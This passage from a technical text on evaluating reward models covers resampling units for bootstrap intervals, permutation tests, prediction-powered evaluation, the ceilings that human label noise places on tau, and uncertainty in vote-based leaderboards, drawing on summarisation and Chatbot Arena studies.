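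Grouping also affects what a rank correlation measures. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) defines separate versions of rho within and between groups, and shows that the ordinary pooled rho is approximately a weighted combination of the two. For a reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts, the within-prompt version is the safer choice, even after correcting the standard error of the pooled rho.

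### Which units to resample

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a coefficient by recomputing it on a thousand or more datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original. The evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values as the interval. The evaluator should draw whole prompts, keeping all the comparisons that belong to each, because drawing single comparisons would wrongly treat them as independent.

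*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas from language models, paired up four proposals for each of 200 research contexts, giving 1,200 pairs. Resampling contexts instead of pairs widened the intervals for the models' Bradley–Terry scores by 11% to 27%. The order of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the correction did not affect the conclusion.

The choice of unit also determines the population to which an interval applies:

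| Units resampled | Units held fixed | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Systems | The same systems on new prompts |
| Systems | Prompts | New systems on the same prompts |
| Prompts and systems | Neither | New systems on new prompts |

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, resampled items to compare two rankings of six language models, one from expert labels and one from crowdworkers' labels. The rankings were identical (tau = 1), with a 95% interval from 0.867 to 1. Six models form 15 pairs, so the lower end corresponds to a single reversed pair. The interval describes how the agreement might change with other items, but not how well the two groups would agree about six other models.

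Annotators are a third possible resampling unit. In PRISM, as Jha notes, only one participant rates each conversation, so resampling participants also keeps conversations intact. In other datasets, each prompt has several annotators and each annotator judges many prompts. For data with this crossed structure, such as film ratings, Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet. If prompts are rows and annotators are columns, the counting rule in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) means that when an annotator is drawn twice and a prompt three times, the annotator's vote on that prompt counts six times.

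Owen's formulas show how much the choice can matter. Let $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ be the parts of the variance due to prompts, annotators and everything else. If there are $N$ votes, with $\nu_P$ votes per prompt and $\nu_A$ per annotator, the true variance of the average is

$$\frac{\nu_P\sigma_P^2 + \nu_A\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}{N}.$$

In a version of the earlier 2,000-vote example, each prompt gets five votes from different people and each annotator casts 50 votes. Prompts account for 20% of the variance and annotators for 5%.

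| Method | Variance, relative to independent votes |
|---|---|
| Resample votes | 1 |
| Resample prompts | 1.8 |
| Resample prompts and annotators | 6.25 |
| True value | 4.25 |

Resampling prompts alone misses most of the extra variance. Resampling both prompts and annotators overestimates the variance, making the standard error 21% too large. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data, but the overestimate is small when groups are large and the unexplained part of the variance does not dominate. Subtracting twice the vote-level variance gives the right answer here (6.25 − 2 = 4.25), though with real data it can produce a negative variance estimate. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to three or more factors, such as prompts, annotators and systems, with a method that also mildly overestimates the variance.

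### The summarisation experiments

The most detailed tests of these choices for rank correlation come from research on automatic summarisation. Researchers in that field had long judged metrics by their correlation with human ratings, usually without confidence intervals. The most common metric, ROUGE, counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) used three datasets with human ratings: TAC 2008 (58 systems, 48 inputs), SummEval (16 systems, 100 inputs) and REALSumm (25 systems, 100 inputs). In each of 1,000 trials, they split the systems and the inputs into random halves, computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The table gives the success rates for the system-level Pearson correlation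 of QAEval, a metric that checks whether a summary answers questions about the reference summary.

| Method | TAC 2008 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues took 95% as the target and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs was best. That target is too high, because the correlation in the second half also has sampling error. If both halves have equal, normally distributed errors, a correct 95% interval contains the second correlation only about 83% of the time. By this standard, resampling systems alone gives intervals that are only slightly too narrow, while resampling both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the three datasets, as Owen's theory would predict. Resampling only inputs still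 gives intervals that are much too narrow. Evaluators who want to generalise to new systems therefore have to resample systems, and resampling inputs as well is the more cautious choice.

The resulting intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word phrases, the interval for system-level tau ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008 and from −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. On SummEval, then, ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. The dataset's 16 systems were evidently too few to establish whether the metric ranks systems very well or no better than chance.

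In a follow-up, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tried to reduce this uncertainty without new human ratings. People had rated summaries of only 100 articles, but metrics can cheaply score all 11,490 in the test set. Scoring every article cut the variance of the metrics' system averages by about 99%. The effect on the intervals for tau depended on the resampling unit:

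| Units resampled | Narrowing on SummEval | Narrowing on REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 51% | 16% |
| Both | 14% | 12% |
| Systems | 1% | 6% |

The 51% improvement applies to the same 16 systems on new articles. When the systems were also new, the improvement was 14%, and with that improvement an interval as wide as ROUGE-2's would still span about 0.8. The human ratings also remained noisy, as rankings of the systems from two random samples of 100 rated articles agreed with a tau of only 0.80 to 0.85.

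The follow-up also tested how well metrics order systems with similar scores. In recent papers, new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.08 on SummEval and 0 on REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. These low values are uncertain. SummEval had only about 24 such pairs, many of which share a system, and the standard error would be 0.2 even if the pairs were independent.

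### Comparing two metrics on the same data

Two metrics or reward models should be tested on the same prompts, because some of their errors then cancel, as they do for two taus computed on the same items. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe a score as the sum of a system's quality, an item's difficulty and noise. An item's difficulty is the same for every system, so subtracting one system's score from another's removes it. If the accuracies of two reward models each have a standard error of 1 percentage point and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 points if the models are tested on separate sets. When comparisons share prompts, Miller applies the cluster calculation to the differences.

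For rank correlations, a permutation test asks how large a difference would arise if the two metrics were interchangeable. The evaluator:

1. puts both metrics' scores on a common scale;
2. swaps their scores at random, with probability one half for each unit;
3. recomputes both correlations with the human ratings and records the difference;
4. repeats this many times and counts how often the simulated difference exceeds the real one.

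A permutation test compares two metrics by randomly swapping their scores. Its p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the metrics' correlations with human judgments differ by at least as much as they did in the original data. A swap can cover all of a system's scores, all of an input's scores or the scores of a single summary. Deutsch and colleagues recommend swapping by single summary, and they expect the results to generalise to new systems and inputs.

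In one study, researchers measured power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, by comparing ROUGE-1 with weakened versions that used only a random part of each summary's words. On SummEval, a test that swapped the two metrics' scores for individual summaries detected the difference most often. At the system level, a bootstrap that resampled both systems and inputs almost never detected it, and neither did Williams' test, a formula popular in machine translation research. Williams' test does better when correlations are high. Among 231 comparisons of translation metrics with correlations of about 0.9, it found 81 significant differences, but only 3 after the researchers lowered the average correlation to 0.6.

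These results may overstate the advantage of swapping single summaries. If one metric consistently overrates a particular system, random swaps across 100 inputs average this tendency out, so both metrics have similar system averages and the simulated differences are small. The observed difference then looks significant even if it depends on the particular systems in the dataset. The experiment measured how often each test detected a weakened metric, not how often it wrongly separated two equally good ones. For claims about new systems, swapping all of a system's scores together is more defensible, although it probably has less power.

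In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) examined how statistical power depends on the amount of human data. They divided reference summaries into short factual statements and asked annotators which statements each system's summary contained. This gave about 22,000 rated summaries from 28 systems. For two systems 1 to 2 ROUGE-1 points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and about 0.50 with 500, both below the 0.80 that researchers usually aim for.

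Their analysis of 190 pairs formed from 20 metrics found the same pattern, in which tests seldom separated metrics with similar system-level taus and using more articles made a significant result more likely. The 190 pairs provide much less evidence than 190 separate experiments because each metric appears in 19 pairs, six of the 20 metrics are versions of ROUGE, and all were tested on the same 12 systems. The researchers also don't know which metrics truly differ, so the results show how often the tests give a significant result, which equals power only if the metrics do differ.

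Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Nine reward models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 1.8 significant differences on average. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, adjusts for this by applying Holm's correction to every pair, including those a researcher might not report.

### Saving human judgements with automatic scores

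Prediction-powered evaluation, a more recent approach, uses a metric to make human evaluation more precise instead of replacing it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to the average quality difference between two translation systems. People score both systems on $L$ inputs, and the metric scores them on those and on $U$ others. The estimate is

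$$\hat\delta = \bar Y_L + \lambda\,(\bar F_U - \bar F_L),$$

where $\bar Y_L$ is the average human score difference, and $\bar F_L$ and $\bar F_U$ are the metric's average differences on the two sets of inputs. The term in brackets corrects for an unrepresentative human-scored sample. If the metric is biased towards one system, the bias affects both averages equally and cancels. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the metric's score differences follow the human ones.

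With the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction $\frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2$, where $L$ is the number of inputs people judge, $U$ is the number scored only by the metric, and $r$ is the correlation between human and metric score differences. If $L$ is 100, $U$ is 800 and $r$ is 0.6, the variance falls by 32%. Human evaluation alone would need 147 inputs for the same precision.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets with 11 to 17 systems each. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 without, and treated the average over the full dataset as the truth. Intervals based only on the language-model metric GEMBA contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals stayed close to 95% and were narrower than those from human scores alone. The new tests had consistently higher power than human-only tests.

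In simulations with few human scores, the version based on a normal approximation rejected true null hypotheses too often. A permutation version avoided this, but it assumes that the score differences are symmetric about their means. The coverage experiment drew inputs one at a time, so it could not reveal errors caused by grouping. If many inputs came from the same document, the intervals could still be too narrow.

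Gao and colleagues also use the squared correlation to rank metrics. Their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio averages $r^2$ over all pairs of systems, and a value of 0.4 means that the metric reduces the number of human judgements needed by about 40%. On Japanese–English data from 2023, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly on this ratio, compared with 272 on system-level tau. The ratio uses differences on every input, whereas tau uses only the order of 17 system averages. However, the test permuted inputs and kept the systems fixed, so the 500 differences may not hold for new systems.

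### Applying these results to reward models

The reasoning about resampling units applies directly to reward models, because an evaluator who correlates a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots with a human ranking faces the same problem as the summarisation researchers. The interval widths from the summarisation research do not apply, since they depend on the systems, ratings and metrics used, and most of those metrics needed a reference summary.

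Preference data are also less complete than the summarisation datasets, in which every system summarised every article. In Chatbot Arena, each prompt usually has answers from only two models, so evaluators cannot resample a full table of systems and prompts. They can resample voters and, separately, language models. The 16,038 comparisons in the test set described earlier came from 6,120 people, an average of 2.6 each. If everyone had cast about the same number of votes and the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be only 1.16, but a few very active voters could raise it considerably.

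Training adds another source of variation, because the same method gives a different reward model with each random seed. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) compares reward objectives by averaging results within each prompt and then resampling prompts and training seeds independently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used a crossed bootstrap to compare training methods, with five matched seeds. Resampling prompts alone describes only the particular reward models the researchers trained. Resampling seeds as well allows some inference about the training method, although five seeds are a small sample of possible training runs.

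Prediction-powered evaluation suits reward models well when the aim is to compare two language models. It uses the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves for each prompt cancels, and $\lambda$ adjusts for the scale. But a high saving ratio does not show that a reward model is suitable for training. The ratio depends on the squared correlation, which has no sign, so a reward model that consistently preferred the worse answer could save many human judgements and would still train a policy to give worse answers.

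Training a policy against a reward model also changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Developers usually don't tune summarisation systems to the metric that evaluates them, although some do. In RLHF, the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and it may find kinds of answers that the evaluation data never included. Resampling only reuses answers already in the dataset, so even a confidence interval that allows for new prompts, annotators and systems does not cover this change.

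## Noise and disagreement in the human labels

People misread answers, click carelessly and change their minds when labeling. They also disagree because they want different things. A confidence interval for tau shows how much the coefficient would vary across new samples with the same kind of labels. Those samples would contain similar mistakes, so more data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

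### Random errors

Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, and a reward model gives it the higher score with probability $A$. The human label names the wrong answer with probability $q$, whether or not the reward model is right. The reward model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed accuracy is

$$A_{\text{obs}} = A(1-q) + (1-A)q.$$

Tau for single pairs is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives

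$$\tau_{\text{obs}} = (1-2q)\,\tau.$$

If q is 0.25, a reward model that is right 85% of the time scores 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5%, and its tau falls from 0.70 to 0.35. A perfect reward model would score only 75%.

An evaluator who knows q can calculate a reward model's true accuracy from its observed agreement with the labels, but the result is sensitive to q. Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of single votes in the Chatbot Arena data. Its true accuracy would be 83% if q were 0.25 and 71% if q were 0.10.

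Errors of this kind don't change the expected order of reward models, but they shrink the gaps in measured accuracy. With an error rate of $q = 25\%$, true accuracies of 85% and 80% become 67.5% and 65%. On a shared test set, the evaluator then needs about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many comparisons to detect the difference. This is four times as many here, because the gap halves while the two models still disagree on the same number of pairs. Collecting more labels per pair also helps by reducing the error rate. The majority of three independent labels is wrong 16% of the time instead of 25%, and the majority of five is wrong 10% of the time.

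The ranking of reward models is no longer reliable if people share the models' mistakes. Suppose people choose the worse answer in 25% of pairs because they favour length, and a reward model with the same bias makes the same mistake on 15% of pairs and no others. It agrees with people on the 75% of pairs that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 90%, while a perfect model scores 75%. Adding annotators who also favour length would make this worse.

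If q exceeds one half, tau changes sign. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the known reward in two simulated control tasks and found that people contradicted it in 60% and 55% of cases. A reward model that reproduced the known reward perfectly would have taus of −0.2 and −0.1 against those preferences. The paper attributes the contradictions to noise, but random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless chance explains the excess, people were probably judging something other than the programmed reward.

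### Close pairs attract more errors

People make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal. For pair $i$, let $q_i$ be the error rate and $c_i = 1-2q_i$ the pair's clarity, which is 1 if everyone picks the better answer and 0 if votes split evenly. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the reward model orders the pair correctly and −1 if it does not. If people's errors are unrelated to the model's, the expected tau is

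$$\tau_{\text{obs}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_i\,s_i.$$

Each pair counts in proportion to its clarity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.2 gives a clarity of 0.10, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so a pair with a gap of 3 counts nine times as much as a pair with a gap of 0.2. The highest possible tau is the average clarity.

Label noise can put a low ceiling on a reward model's agreement with human labels, even when people behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and in 33.6% of them the preferred answer had the lower true reward. A perfect reward model would agree with the other 66.4%, which gives a tau of 0.33.

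When some pairs are easier to judge than others, label noise can reverse the order of two reward models. In the next table, half the pairs are clear and have a 5% label error rate, and the other half are close and have a 45% rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on clear pairs | 95% | 85% |
| True accuracy on close pairs | 55% | 75% |
| True accuracy overall | 75% | 80% |
| Observed accuracy overall | 70.5% | 67% |

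Model B is right more often, but model A agrees with more labels, because labels on close pairs contain almost no information. This reversal can happen only if each model is more accurate at a different level of clarity. If one model is at least as accurate as the other at every level, and label errors are unrelated to the models' errors, the models' expected order by agreement is correct.

Whether the reversal is a problem depends on how the reward model is used. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does a user little harm, so model A may well be the better choice when answers differ widely in quality. In best-of-n sampling from a single language model, most answers are close in quality, and model B has the advantage. Extra votes are an expensive way to reveal that advantage, because if each vote has a 45% chance of being wrong, the majority of five votes is still wrong 41% of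 the time.

### How often annotators agree

Nobody observes q directly, but agreement between annotators gives some information about it. If two people label the same pair independently, they agree with probability $g = (1-q)^2 + q^2$, so $2g-1 = (1-2q)^2$. When clarity varies between pairs, $2g-1$ is the average of $c_i^2$. Since clarity lies between 0 and 1, its average, the ceiling on tau, must satisfy

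$$2g-1 \;\le\; \tau_{\max} \;\le\; \sqrt{2g-1}.$$

The upper limit applies if all pairs are equally clear. The lower limit applies if every pair is either obvious or a coin flip.

| Agreement between two labels | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible tau |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 68% | 68% to 80% | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| 75% | 75% to 85% | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 80% | 80% to 89% | 0.60 to 0.77 |

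The common practice of treating human agreement as the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is therefore too strict except in the extreme case. A model with 75% accuracy on data with 68% human agreement has not necessarily exploited a flaw in the test.

Reported agreement on preference comparisons mostly falls within the table's range. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts and agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, above the paper's comparison range of 60% to 75%. They could declare a tie, so the formula is only approximate for these data. Language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. That makes their labels more repeatable, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

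In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged a pair again made the same choice 68% of the time overall. If all pairs were equally clear, this would imply an error rate of 20%, with a plausible range of 12% to 31% from sampling error alone. The paper's own reward model reached 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences, which had a repeat rate of 73.9%. If that repeat rate reflects a constant error rate, the highest achievable accuracy against the recorded labels is about 85%, and the model's accuracy against participants' stable preferences is about 83%.

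Researchers can also look for suspicious labels without collecting repeat labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, to several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are not error rates, because a label may be flagged when the model's prediction is wrong. If 48% of SHP's two-way labels were wrong, the dataset would contain almost no information about preferences.

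Averages over many people can be far more stable than single votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about how chatbots place advertisements in their answers. When the researchers estimated preferences separately from random halves of the data, the reliability was 0.975 for advertisements labelled as such and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. These figures measure how well the average preference repeats, and the paper notes that they are not a ceiling for human performance. A reward model tested on single votes is still limited by the much lower ceiling for individual judgements.

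Annotators can also agree closely when answers differ greatly in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the Pearson correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. Noise in such ratings is too small to explain a large gap between people's ratings and an automatic judge's.

### Mistakes, values and missing preferences

The formulas above treat the majority's choice as correct and every other vote as an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that in preference data, differences between annotators express different human values rather than errors. It recommends that developers choose annotators who represent the target population and keep each person's labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that methods designed for diverse preferences can still hide acceptable alternatives if they end by selecting a single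 target.

A single vote per pair cannot show whether people disagree because of error or because of taste. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. Their votes look exactly like those from a population that prefers brevity but errs 40% of the time. In both cases, a reward model with one score per answer can agree with at most 60% of votes. But if the split reflects taste, a model that takes the user's taste as input could reach 100%, and collecting more votes per pair would only measure the size of the minority.

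Repeated judgements by the same person can distinguish noise from stable differences in taste. People whose tastes differ but are stable disagree with one another but make the same choices when asked again. In the memory study, participants judged answers to their own questions, so differences in values between people cannot explain why 32% of choices did not repeat.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that some responses express neither a mistake nor a value, because the annotator had no preference to report. It cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one from the wording. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator rated identical exchanges at least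 15 points apart. They classified 57% as having no underlying preference and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages depend on judgements about content and apply only to cases selected for inconsistency.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is directional, which would violate the assumption of symmetric errors. Part of this pattern may be mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models.

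Removing responses that reflect no underlying preference should raise the highest tau a reward model can reach. Removing annotators with stable minority preferences also raises it, but only by excluding people the model was supposed to represent. Consistency checks can help separate these groups, but they miss annotators who consistently apply different meanings of "helpful".

### Rewards from annotators of unequal reliability

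Some statistical models allow q to depend on the annotator. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference in reward by a "rationality" factor $\kappa(x)$ that depends on the annotator's characteristics $x$:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa(x)\,[r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_0)]\big),$$

where $s$ is the prompt. With a reward difference of 1, someone with a factor of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and someone with a factor of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A negative factor describes a person who tends to choose the worse answer.

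The likelihood is convex in the reward parameters when the rationality parameters are fixed, and vice versa, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between small updates to each. Under conditions that include a good starting point, the estimates are normally distributed in large samples, which gives a confidence interval for every reward.

The researchers fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. Estimated rationality was higher for people somewhat familiar with language models and lower for those unsure whether they had used one directly. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.196 to 0.210 for the first effect), but they were calculated as if the comparisons were independent. Each participant supplied many comparisons, so the intervals probably overstate how much the data reveal about differences between people.

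The model also assumes that everyone with a positive factor ranks answers in the same order and differs only in how precisely they follow it, so it treats disagreement among them as error. This assumption fails when one group prefers brief answers and another prefers detailed ones, and calling either group less rational would mislabel a difference in taste.

Liu and colleagues question pairwise accuracy based only on estimated rewards, because it counts a tiny difference as a definite choice. In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so they would declare a tie. The principle is sound, but their main formula adds the variances of the two rewards as if the estimates were independent. Both rewards come from the same fitted parameters, so their errors are usually correlated. For two identical answers,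 the difference is exactly zero, yet the formula would still give a wide interval. The formula may therefore produce too many ties.

They also used the intervals in best-of-n sampling, choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence limit. A separate reward model scored these answers higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, though many of the gains were small.

### Automatic labels on contested items

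Evaluators often ask whether an automatic judge agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test can be too easy to pass when it includes items that people disagree on. The paper uses four main datasets with several human labels per item. SNLI and MNLI contain judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, SummEval ratings of summaries, and MT-Bench preferences between chatbot answers. The automatic labels came from language models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4.

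The following results compare Claude 3 Sonnet with five human annotators per item on one part of MNLI. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Annotators who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between human and machine majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
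| Five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the machine seems to match people, but it appears better than people on contested items and worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues also simulated two annotators and a random labeller. When the annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, and any third label must match one of them. The random labeller can therefore look better than a person if enough items are contested.

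Part of the contrast is true by construction. On unanimous items, the five annotators agree perfectly, so the machine can only match or trail them. A new annotator could trail them too. If every annotator independently gives the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions, a sixth will match the unanimous label only about 90% of the time. A machine with the same error rate will therefore look worse than people even though it is equally accurate. The paper also compares the machine with a single annotator, but on unanimous items that annotator's label is the same as the majority's.

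The overall comparison has a separate flaw that supports the paper's warning. Both people's errors lower their agreement with each other, but the machine is compared with a majority vote, which has fewer errors than one person's labels. If each person is right 75% of the time (q = 0.25), two people agree 62.5% of the time. A machine that is right only 68% of the time agrees about as often with the majority of three people. To make the comparison fair, an evaluator can set one annotator aside and compare both that annotator and the machine with the majority of the others. Grouping items by how much the remaining annotators agree then shows where the machine does worse than a person.

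In some of the data, rank correlation was less sensitive to human uncertainty than alpha was. For summary coherence, Mistral's tau with the median human rating was 0.56 on items with unanimous ratings and 0.52 on the most contested items. When a single annotator's rating replaced the median, tau on the most contested items fell to 0.34, as expected from attenuation.

The evidence on preferences is more limited. For Claude-v1 against GPT-3.5, GPT-4's alpha with the human majority was 0.54 over 36 items, compared with 0.40 between people. On the 14 unanimous items, GPT-4's alpha fell to 0.25. In another comparison, GPT-4 matched 85% of unanimous human verdicts but had an alpha of −0.05, because nearly all verdicts favoured the same model, which made chance agreement high. A low alpha on a small set of items with one-sided verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a judge is bad.

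Besides stratifying results by human uncertainty, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a single correct label. They group items by their majority or median human label, compare the distributions of human and machine labels in each group using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results, weighted by group size. Zero means the distributions are identical. The measure accounts for human variation, but errors on different items can cancel within a group, so the researchers recommend it as a supplement. It also requires a distribution of machine labels. A reward model with fixed scores provides one only if the evaluator converts score differences into probabilities.

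The paper assumes that machine errors are mostly systematic and reproducible. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) qualifies this assumption. Two small GPT models repeatedly judged the same pairs of answers on 29 tasks and reversed about 14% of their verdicts. The median rates were only 4% and 6%, because most reversals occurred on a few questions, where one model reversed itself up to 56% of the time. Like people, these judges were inconsistent mainly on particular items, so repeating a comparison can reveal some of their uncertainty, but not a bias that affects every repetition.

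### Rankings built from votes

At the system level, label errors affect the human ranking itself. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) tests how few votes must be removed to change the top of a leaderboard. The method estimates each vote's influence on the difference between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, removes the most influential votes, refits the scores and checks the new order. The refit confirms every reported reversal, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

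| Source of votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

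In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to expert annotators and carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so wider gaps between their scores may be part of the reason.

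These are worst cases, and losing two random votes would almost never matter. The results show that the first-place model had a very small lead. They are less of a concern for tau, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 45 models reverses one of 990 pairs and changes tau by only 0.002.

*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) explains why ordinary confidence intervals do not work for ranks. Ranks are whole numbers that can jump after a tiny change in the scores, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them and the usual bootstrap can fail. If two models are equally good, each comes first in half of all datasets, however many votes people cast. The share of bootstrap samples that put a given model ahead is then about equally likely to be 5%, 50% or 95%. Chandra and Xie instead simulate the random noise behind the data and keep the rankings compatible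 with the observed data, which guarantees coverage in finite samples.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, start from differences between scores, which behave better than ranks:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model's score can depend on features of the prompt.
2. Compute confidence intervals for the score differences, wide enough that all of them hold together with 95% probability.
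3. Call a pair statistically resolved if its interval excludes zero, and unresolved if it includes zero.
4. For each model, count the others that are clearly better and clearly worse.

If $b$ of $M$ models are clearly better than a given model and $w$ are clearly worse, that model's rank lies between $b+1$ and $M-w$. For example, if two of ten models are clearly better and three are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 7.

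They applied the method to ten models in a dataset of about 140,000 Arena votes, leaving out ties. For prompts tagged only as coding, Qwen-Max ranked first with an interval from 1 to 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fourth with an interval from 1 to 8. Results were much clearer for some other tags. Grok-4 was the only model whose interval included first place on prompts tagged only for specificity, and Amazon Nova's interval contained only last place on those tagged only for creativity. These intervals are valid for one model at a time, so a claim about the whole ranking needs the wider simultaneous intervals.

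Two models may differ even when the data cannot establish which ranks higher. In a separate analysis of five models, every model's rank interval ran from 1 to 5 for prompts longer than 1,127 tokens. The analysis assumes that scores change linearly with prompt length, so its predictions become very uncertain at extreme lengths whether or not the models differ.

Zhang (2026), in *Ranking with Confidence*, avoids the Bradley–Terry model and gives intervals for two older voting rules. The Borda rule orders items by their average rank, and the Copeland rule orders them by the number of opponents they beat by majority. To find an item's worst and best possible ranks, Zhang compares its lower limit with the others' upper limits, and its upper limit with their lower limits. The theory assumes that rankers and items are independent, which is doubtful for related language models. The normal approximation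 generally fails for Copeland ranks, so Zhang enlarges the variance as a safeguard.

### Tau against an uncertain ranking

A tau between a reward model's ranking and a vote-based ranking inherits the errors in the votes. Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that the votes put language models $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the reward model orders them correctly and −1 if it does not. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the expected tau over $M$ models is

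$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau] = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-2e_{ij})\,s_{ij}.$$

The formula for noisy labels also applies to pairs of language models, as it does to pairs of answers. With 20 language models, if the order of 30 of the 190 pairs were effectively random and the rest were certain, a perfect reward model would have an expected tau of 160/190 = 0.84. Athene-RM-70B's tau of 0.82 would then be close to the maximum.

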